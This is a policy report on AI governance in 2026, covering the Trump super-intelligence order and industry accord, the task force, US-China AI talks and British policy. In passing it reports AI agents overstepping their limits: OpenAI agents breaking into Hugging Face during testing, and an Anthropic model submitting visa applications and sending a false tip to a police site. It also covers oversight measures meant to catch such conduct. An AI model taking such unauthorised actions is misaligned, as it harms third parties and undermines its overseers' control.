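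### The order and the accord of 29 September

The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "super intelligence" the official term for AI. It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported. That period ended on 28 November. On the same day as the order, Trump separately asked Congress to write the new term into law.

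The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on his own social network, has one page of text and one of signatures. It is separate from the order and lacks even an executive order's authority over federal agencies. Six people signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the promises AI companies made to Biden in 2023, did not sign the accord.

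According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of checks. The first is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), in training and in use. These controls have to cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that faults are fixed. The third is an independent auditor or evaluator that checks the same things, and the fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

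The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology works "in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

Trump's June order had covered only hacking. Under the accord's first layer, which deserved more attention than it got, companies are to watch for misalignment during training, long before release, and prevent the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's agents had shown in July. Safety researchers had wanted both for years. At least in the accord's wording, their concern about control influenced Trump more than it had in the spring.

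The accord sets no penalty for a company that does not comply. It creates no legal duty, gives no dates, and names no official to judge whether a company has kept its word. The reports go to directors rather than to the government or the public. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), although courts can normally enforce a constitution.

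People described the accord in different ways, which allowed all of them to call it a success. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same word. Sacks wrote on X that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the matter closed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

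### What moved Trump in that week

No participant has publicly explained how Trump went from the speech to the accord, so everything here is inference. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", and the clause about models that hack supports this. But the worst of those failures happened in July and METR published its findings in August, so Trump knew or could have known about them when he spoke in New York. The failures help to explain why there was an accord, but they do not explain a change of mind within a week.

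Trump's own officials may have pushed him. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, who had revived the June order, were still working behind the scenes for some oversight. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and voters were anxious about AI. Trump had also held talks with Xi that month, which led to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Any of these could have influenced him, and there is no way at present to rank them.

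The evidence better supports the explanation that Trump hardly changed his views. At the United Nations he rejected rules for AI, and the accord contains none. On the morning of the 29th he was still promising not to "stifle" the technology, and afterwards he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". But the accord did change his position in the argument. While Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Amodei were all asking for restraint, he was defending the industry from regulation that its own leaders said it needed. After the accord, he could point to their signatures on a voluntary scheme.

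It is not known who wrote the accord. Basu says Trump "extracted" it from the companies, which implies that they gave up something. Zuckerberg called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to", which sounds more like the most that the least willing signatory would accept. The White House may have been preparing it for weeks, in which case the speech was never the whole of Trump's policy. Or it may have prepared the accord hastily, since in May it had invited much the same people to a ceremony at a day's notice. It is also not known whether Amodei asked for stronger terms and lost, or why he and the other advocates of a slowdown signed an accord that does not slow AI development. They may have signed because it would have been risky to refuse a president who had already taken Anthropic's models offline once.

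### The task force under Jay Clayton

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work out the government's policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had fought Biden's safety order. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

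The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are responsible for the accord. Michael is building a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor is consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

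The group includes people from each of the White House camps of the spring. Curi lists both Michael and Sacks among those wary of anything that slows development, although officials had told Politico in May that the Pentagon wanted stronger measures. Both reports could be right if Michael mainly wanted early access to the models, as WIRED's sources had said.

Kupor told Curi that the worst thing officials could do was to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. He has a point. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would have needed regular revision. But Amodei's plan relies mostly on testers and waiting periods, which do not require anyone to know in advance what the next model can do. Kupor added that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, saying "we need to win".

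In the first case, which came before the first meeting, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications to the US government during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, had described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by government agencies. In one incident, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police complained that it took two months to detect and report.

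The task force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not specify the consequences. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that participants in that week's meeting discussed no new laws or rules. After June, though, companies could guess at the consequences, because the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a product off the market with a letter. A warning from officials of the same government therefore carries some weight even without a law to enforce it.

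The meeting also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It is to cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". These advisers may be the president's council on science and technology, which Sacks co-chairs. If so, he would be helping to assess a danger he has called exaggerated for two years.

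### Can securities law enforce the accord?

Kupor and other officials reject the complaint that the accord is too weak. They believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have such severe consequences under securities law that they rival traditional government oversight. The idea comes from people who know securities law, including Clayton, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.

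If an auditor told the committee of directors that a lab's controls did not work, and the company went on assuring investors that its models were under control, it would be knowingly misleading them. When the truth came out and the shares fell, the investors could sue for fraud. Shareholders could also sue the directors for ignoring the warning, under company law rather than securities law. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Delaware court let shareholders bring such a suit against Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

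The officials are right that an audit changes a company's position. But securities law punishes companies for deceiving investors, not for building dangerous technology. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. That warning gives it a good defence against investors who later complain that they weren't told, but it doesn't make the technology any safer. A company can also keep quiet, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

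Securities fraud law is also poorly suited to this purpose because it protects investors, who can sue to recover their losses. Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI, and neither could a hospital whose computers an escaped agent had shut down. The dangers that most worry safety researchers would fall largely on people who own no shares. Because these suits follow the harm, they also cannot deter a disaster that would leave no court to hear them.

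Relying on securities law also has practical gaps. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, and Altman said in September that it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anti-fraud rules still apply when it sells shares privately, but it publishes far less than a listed company, so investors have less information for spotting false statements. A board that fears lawsuits may also prefer an auditor who writes vague reports. Traditional oversight, by contrast, can stop a product before it hurts anyone, as the FDA does with drugs. Securities law gives companies a good reason not to lie about their audits, but that is less than the officials claim for it.

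### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the leaders of the task force and set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes what the White House published that evening. SpaceX is one of the six companies because it owns xAI.

| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
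| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | January 2027 |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but still called the accord nonbinding. Both judgments seem fair. Deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check, and on New Year's Day any journalist can ask six companies who their auditor is. The deadlines also fall before the task force's term ends in February, so it will know whether the companies met them when it makes its recommendations.

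The auditors have no deadline, as Stan points out. The board committees may therefore meet in January to review compliance before any auditor has reported to them, and the companies only "aim" to hold those meetings. A bigger problem is that each company is to have its own "minimum internal standards", whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote. An auditor can establish that a lab meets its own standards, but not that those standards are sufficient. The regular meetings that the companies promised in September could produce common standards. Until they do, a lab with strict standards might look worse in its audit than a lab with lax ones.

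### The cryptography disclosure

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) followed two days later. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to complete their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

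On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The timing suggests that the agency already knew of the discovery, though it has not said so. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

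The disclosure is a very strong example for supporters of self-policing. Two competitors found weaknesses that criminals and spies would pay a fortune for, then went to the authorities and announced the discovery together, though no law required it. The same facts also support Amodei. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so the danger again arose inside a lab, where his plan would place evaluators, and officials learned of it because the two companies chose to tell them. If two labs found such weaknesses separately, a third may do so too, possibly in a country that shares nothing with Washington.

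The arrangement also gives wide discretion to the officials who are told first. The NSA can use a flaw in widely used cryptography for spying as well as for defence. This time it seems to have chosen to warn at least the people who run the most sensitive systems. The accord has no rules on what the government should do with such a flaw, how long it may keep it secret, or which allies it must tell.

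## China: Xi Jinping's AI policy and his talks with Trump

American debates about slowing AI down usually turn to China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it cannot do so unless China slows down too, China won't, and therefore the United States can't. The third step is a claim about Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader. In July 2026 Xi publicly called for better measures against loss of control, and he discussed AI with Donald Trump at three meetings that year, but he has not offered to slow down.

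### What outsiders can see

Trump's officials described their quarrel over the May order to reporters within days, but outsiders almost never get such an account from Beijing. The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the party, meets in private, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes an approved summary. The public rarely learns what companies or scientists told Xi beforehand. Outsiders have to rely on speeches, party journals, draft regulations and what Chinese companies do after officials have spoken to them.

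The texts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrases. Five documents with the demand that AI stay "always under human control" may reflect one decision by Xi and four officials quoting him. New wording is more informative, particularly if it comes from a senior official.

### Xi's instructions and proposals

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, at which Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi told his colleagues that both the opportunities and the risks of AI were unprecedented for China. He called for laws, ethical rules and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But he spoke at greater length about self-reliance, and wanted the state to mobilise the whole country to overcome its weakness in advanced chips and basic software.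 Such remarks are instructions to the party leadership. Courts cannot fine companies under them, but an official who ignored them would be taking a serious risk.

Xi's proposals to other countries are not binding. He announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The initiative called for human control of AI and opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which China means American export controls.

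Xi (2026) asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. His first recommendation was open cooperation and growth, and his second was safety. He asked all countries to build a system for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had ordered in China fifteen months earlier. He added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He ended the paragraph on safety by asking countries to oppose the stretching of "national security" in AI, another reference to American policy.

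China's partners on AI are mostly developing countries. Xi offered them 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in regions from Africa to Latin America, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also welcomed the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. These governments want access to the technology, as Modi did in New Delhi, and few have asked China to slow down its laboratories. In return for access, they can give China votes at the United Nations and markets for its models.

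Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Sunak, Biden and Trump all declined to give their officials that kind of power over releases. The Chinese tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, above all about politics, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. But the government could use the same procedure to stop the release of a dangerous model.

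On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover a model still in testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the agency cannot pass laws, and China has put off a general AI law before. The cabinet planned to send one to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then left it out of its 2025 plan.

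### The Qiushi essay

The strongest Chinese warning came on 16 November from Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the party's theory journal, Qiushi. Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. Western safety researchers make a similar argument about recursive self-improvement.

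jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects reactions to the essay. Some Chinese readers took the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others thought that the journal might be giving its own view rather than announcing a change of policy.

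Qing Yuan's essay copies the sentences on monitoring, emergency response and human control word for word from Xi's July speech, so that part is certainly official policy. The essay's warning about human survival is not in the speech. Either the editors went further than Xi on their own, or somebody senior allowed them to. Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website on 27 November, which suggests that nobody powerful had objected by then.

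The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and the remedies don't match it. Qing Yuan wants governments to begin with "low sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. That is sensible diplomacy if there is plenty of time, but someone who believed that models were already slipping out of human control would presumably want to begin with the models. Qing Yuan mentions safety "red lines" without saying where they are, asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, and does not ask any developer to slow down.

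Qiushi's website had already discussed loss of control in July. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) compares OpenAI's agents to exam candidates who climb out of the hall and search the teacher's office for the answers. The article explains to ordinary readers how a system without malice can still do harm if it pursues one goal with enough tools. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control completely, and also Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan argues that Europe regulates too strictly for innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and that the break-in was the result. The explanation of the danger seems sincere, though it also serves to criticise Washington. A website commentary has less authority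 than the printed journal, but this one is a useful example of how Chinese officials talk about the danger.

### The scientists who press for safety

Several prominent Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' worries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu, both signed the 2023 extinction statement. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, have written with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about extreme risks from AI.

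The main state bodies for AI policy are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and a national standards committee known as TC260. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers the risk of losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it. In Paris in February 2025, China also presented a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, which is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a single agency with its own staff.

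Chinese scientists have little room to campaign in public against government policy, so they mostly cannot use the publicity that Western researchers depend on. But some can reach decision-makers directly by sitting on expert committees, drafting standards and occasionally lecturing the Politburo, as Zheng did. It is not known whether any of them contributed to the Qiushi essay, or what, if anything, Zheng told Xi about the dangers of AI.

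### What Alibaba and Moonshot need from the state

A Chinese AI company needs official approval to release a chatbot, and often to buy foreign chips or sell itself to a foreign buyer. Alibaba, which builds models and runs a large cloud business, wants more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can supply. So does Moonshot, a start-up that makes the Kimi models.

The state has overruled companies on both chip purchases and ownership. In March 2026 Chinese firms placed orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, then told Nvidia they could not complete the purchases, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star (*Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*). In late April Beijing ordered Meta to undo its completed $2 billion takeover of Manus, a start-up known for AI agents.

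In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains the chip episode as a dispute between "security hawks" and "development boosters" in the bureaucracy. The hawks fear depending on American technology, while the boosters want the computing power now. So when Chinese officials cite security to overrule companies, they are usually not thinking of AI that escapes control.

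Chinese companies do not appear to be asking for restraint either. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post suggests that Chinese firms have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, Xi hears less about the danger from the heads of Chinese labs than Trump hears from Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis. But this is one observer's impression, and a Chinese executive who was worried might not say so publicly.

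### The draft export controls

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

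Preventing misuse does not explain the design very well, because the draft leaves alone the easiest ways for a foreign criminal to reach a Chinese model, which are using an app and downloading published weights. In June Howard Lutnick had treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. The Chinese ministry chose the opposite rule, which lets Alibaba keep selling access to its models abroad. The draft instead restricts the transfer of the technology itself, as in the Manus case. This gives officials more control over where Chinese know-how goes and takes little revenue from the companies. Licensing new open models could become a safety check, because officials could examine the weights before anyone could copy them, but the reported draft does not require them to look for danger.

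### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. US and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

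Claude Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, revived the subject. Lee writes that Chinese officials first dismissed it as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American firms would build such tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. European governments made nearly the same complaint at Evian a month later, but they could ask for access as allies. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. That would require trusting China not to use what it learned for attacks, and Anthropic had accused Beijing the previous November of using Claude for espionage.

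The two governments described the outcome differently. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and when they asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared the following week. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry repeated that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

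Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the fullest American account of the talks. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Both governments could easily support that, because it restricted terrorists and criminals but not their own laboratories and armies. Bessent also said that the United States was able to talk because it was in the lead. Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome his statement that the United States would put American values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

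American officials had modest hopes beforehand. One told reporters that the aim was to "see if we should establish a channel of communication", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, said that China had used the talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge.

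### Nvidia persuades Trump but not Beijing

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was not on the White House's list of 16 business leaders for the trip, but he joined the president's plane when it stopped for fuel in Alaska. The decision looked last-minute, although Nvidia sources told the Chinese magazine Caixin that it had been arranged two days earlier. Elon Musk was the only head of a leading American AI developer on the list. On the second day of the visit, Anthropic published a report arguing that Chinese labs could get within a few months of American labs by using loopholes in the chip controls, renting computers overseas and copying American models.

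Huang had already persuaded Trump to relax the export controls that had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since October 2022. He argued that the controls shut America out of a huge market and encouraged China to build its own chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. The H200 was far better than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China in the previous two years, though it was not the company's most advanced chip. A January 2026 rule required that the American government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing.

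During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so Trump was willing to let one Chinese company buy 50% more processing power than Biden's diffusion rule would have allowed Poland, a NATO ally.

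By late May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips, because Beijing was holding back the purchases. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own". The Fudan University article, which generally takes the Chinese government's side, argues that this explanation leaves out the American conditions. Chinese officials worried that chips that went through an American inspection might come back with hidden flaws, and they disliked paying Washington a share. Both explanations could be true. More than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025 were Chinese-made, which made it easier to refuse Nvidia's.

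American officials gave differing accounts of whether chip controls came up in the talks. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not a major topic. Trump first said that the H200 chip "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen". After the trip, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

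Nvidia's experience is unusual among the companies in this report. It persuaded Trump but then failed to persuade Xi, who cared more about China's independence than about what Chinese companies wanted to buy.

### Washington in September

Xi came to the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account of the talks, he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House reported a firmer agreement than Beijing did, whereas in May Beijing had reported the firmer one. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US, China to set up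 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

At least one American official, Greer, sounded less definite. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as saying there were "no specific new AI developments", and says the two sides had agreed to discuss the incident mechanism.

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words and respects it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but it did not promise to use the term. Although the disagreement is about a word, it is a reason for caution about any agreement with Xi that only the American side has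 described.

The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments distrust each other. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick message could have prevented retaliation. The channel does not require either country to limit its models, and it helps only after something has gone wrong.

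On 26 September, the day after the summit ended, Trump cast doubt on all this. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears that AI would kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as global warming. Asked about China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to the other, according to an Al Jazeera report republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was probably thinking of sharing technology, which an incident channel would not involve, so his remarks do not strictly contradict what his staff had announced. But his officials have little reason to negotiate about a danger he calls a hoax. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six American companies, and at the start of October the press was still reporting that he rejected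 calls to work with China on safety.

### Shenzhen in November

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asian and Pacific economies. There, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi asked the two countries to deal with the security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details, and China's short record of the meeting adds little.

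Bessent said on CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he described this as one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go much further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the 2024 agreement was in writing, and the new one appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that one switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

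A new American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

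It seems odd to offer Chinese companies H200s and then stop them from renting chips abroad. One possible explanation is that overseas data centres hold newer chips than the H200 and Washington collects no share of the rent. Another is that different officials won each argument. The November rule did something Anthropic had wanted in May, although there is no evidence that Anthropic's report caused it.

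### Shared fear or advantage

The hopeful reading of these talks is that Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in frightened both governments, and that this fear could in time lead to limits. The Qiushi essay is the best Chinese evidence for this. Party officials read the journal to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay's warning was probably not meant only to impress foreigners, even if the editors know that foreign analysts read it too. Lee's account of the change of mood after Mythos also supports this reading, since it describes a danger to China itself.

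Alternatively, each side may be talking about safety to gain an advantage. Qing Yuan says export controls imposed by "individual countries" destroy the trust that joint risk assessment would need. By that argument, a danger to humanity is a reason for Washington to drop its chip controls, which Beijing wanted anyway. On the American side, Bessent spoke of spreading American values and said keeping ahead of China was "of utmost importance".

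A government can fear something and also make use of that fear, so we can't tell from speeches which of these readings is right. Better evidence would be either side giving something up for the sake of safety, and by early December neither had done so in the talks. China gave up computing power when it refused the H200, but it did so to avoid dependence. The United States gave up some chip sales with the November rule, but that rule slows only China. A dialogue and an incident channel require almost no sacrifice from either side. All this fits a shared fear of hackers and accidents. It is much weaker evidence that either leader fears losing control of AI enough to restrain his own labs.

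An agreement between China and the United States would matter more than anything either could do alone. As in the invented example at the start, delaying for testing makes much more sense if the rival delays too. For an agreement to work, each government would need a way to check that the other was waiting, such as inspections of large data centres, and nothing they announced in 2026 provides one.

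Washington could also use chip controls to slow China down and spend the extra months testing American models, without asking Xi for anything. Amodei's plan comes close to this. But Trump has said he will not slow down American AI development, so the controls lengthen America's lead without making anyone more careful. They must look to Chinese officials like an attempt to win, which makes it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue for restraint.

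Hart suggested watching whom China sends to the dialogue, because sending technical experts would be a sign that China was serious. The same test applies to the Americans, whose main spokesman on the subject in both May and November was the treasury secretary.

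## Britain from 2024 to 2026: Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham and a warning from government scientists

Britain can do little by itself to slow American or Chinese AI developers, but it has the testing institute that Rishi Sunak founded in 2023. Labour's Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024 promising to regulate the most powerful AI models by law, but left office two years later without having introduced a bill. His Labour successor, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November 2026 that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Six days later his business secretary explained why Britain could not solve the problem with a law of its own.

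### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto, as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This would not have covered the thousands of firms that only use AI. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but none of the roughly 40 bills it listed was about AI. Peter Kyle, who had called Sunak an "inaction man" before becoming technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law within a year.

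The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had hoped to publish a short bill before Christmas that would require companies to hand over large models for testing. The bill would have fixed the main weakness of Sunak's voluntary arrangement. In June the paper reported that Kyle now wanted a bigger bill that also dealt with copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Starmer's government never published it.

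### Growth, a new name and an American deal

In January 2025 Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations of an action plan by Matt Clifford, the investor who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak. The plan called for zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity sooner, and for twenty times as much public computing power by 2030. Starmer said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. Sunak had given much the same reason for waiting, but it was not a reason to oppose a law guaranteeing testers access to AI models.

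Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed a partnership agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, on using AI in public services.

The new name suited the political mood in Washington. JD Vance had just mocked "hand-wringing about safety". But the institute kept studying the risk of losing control of AI. In his *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report and told Parliament that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI. The change was worst for those who wanted the institute to study discrimination.

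During Trump's state visit that September, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, and American companies promised about £31 billion of investment in Britain, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. The deal, which was not legally binding, committed both governments to "pro-innovation" AI policies and to cooperation between their testing institutes. In December the American government suspended it because it wanted concessions on other trade questions, so leaving the labs unregulated had not protected Starmer from American pressure elsewhere.

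### What held up the bill

The best evidence that investment mattered is *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, in which Starmer (2026) told a technology industry audience on 8 June that Britain's approach had "in no small part been shaped by so many people in this room". He called each investment an endorsement of that approach and listed simpler regulation among his achievements. Speakers at trade events flatter their audiences, and most of the people there did not run frontier labs, but few leaders say so openly that industry shaped their approach.

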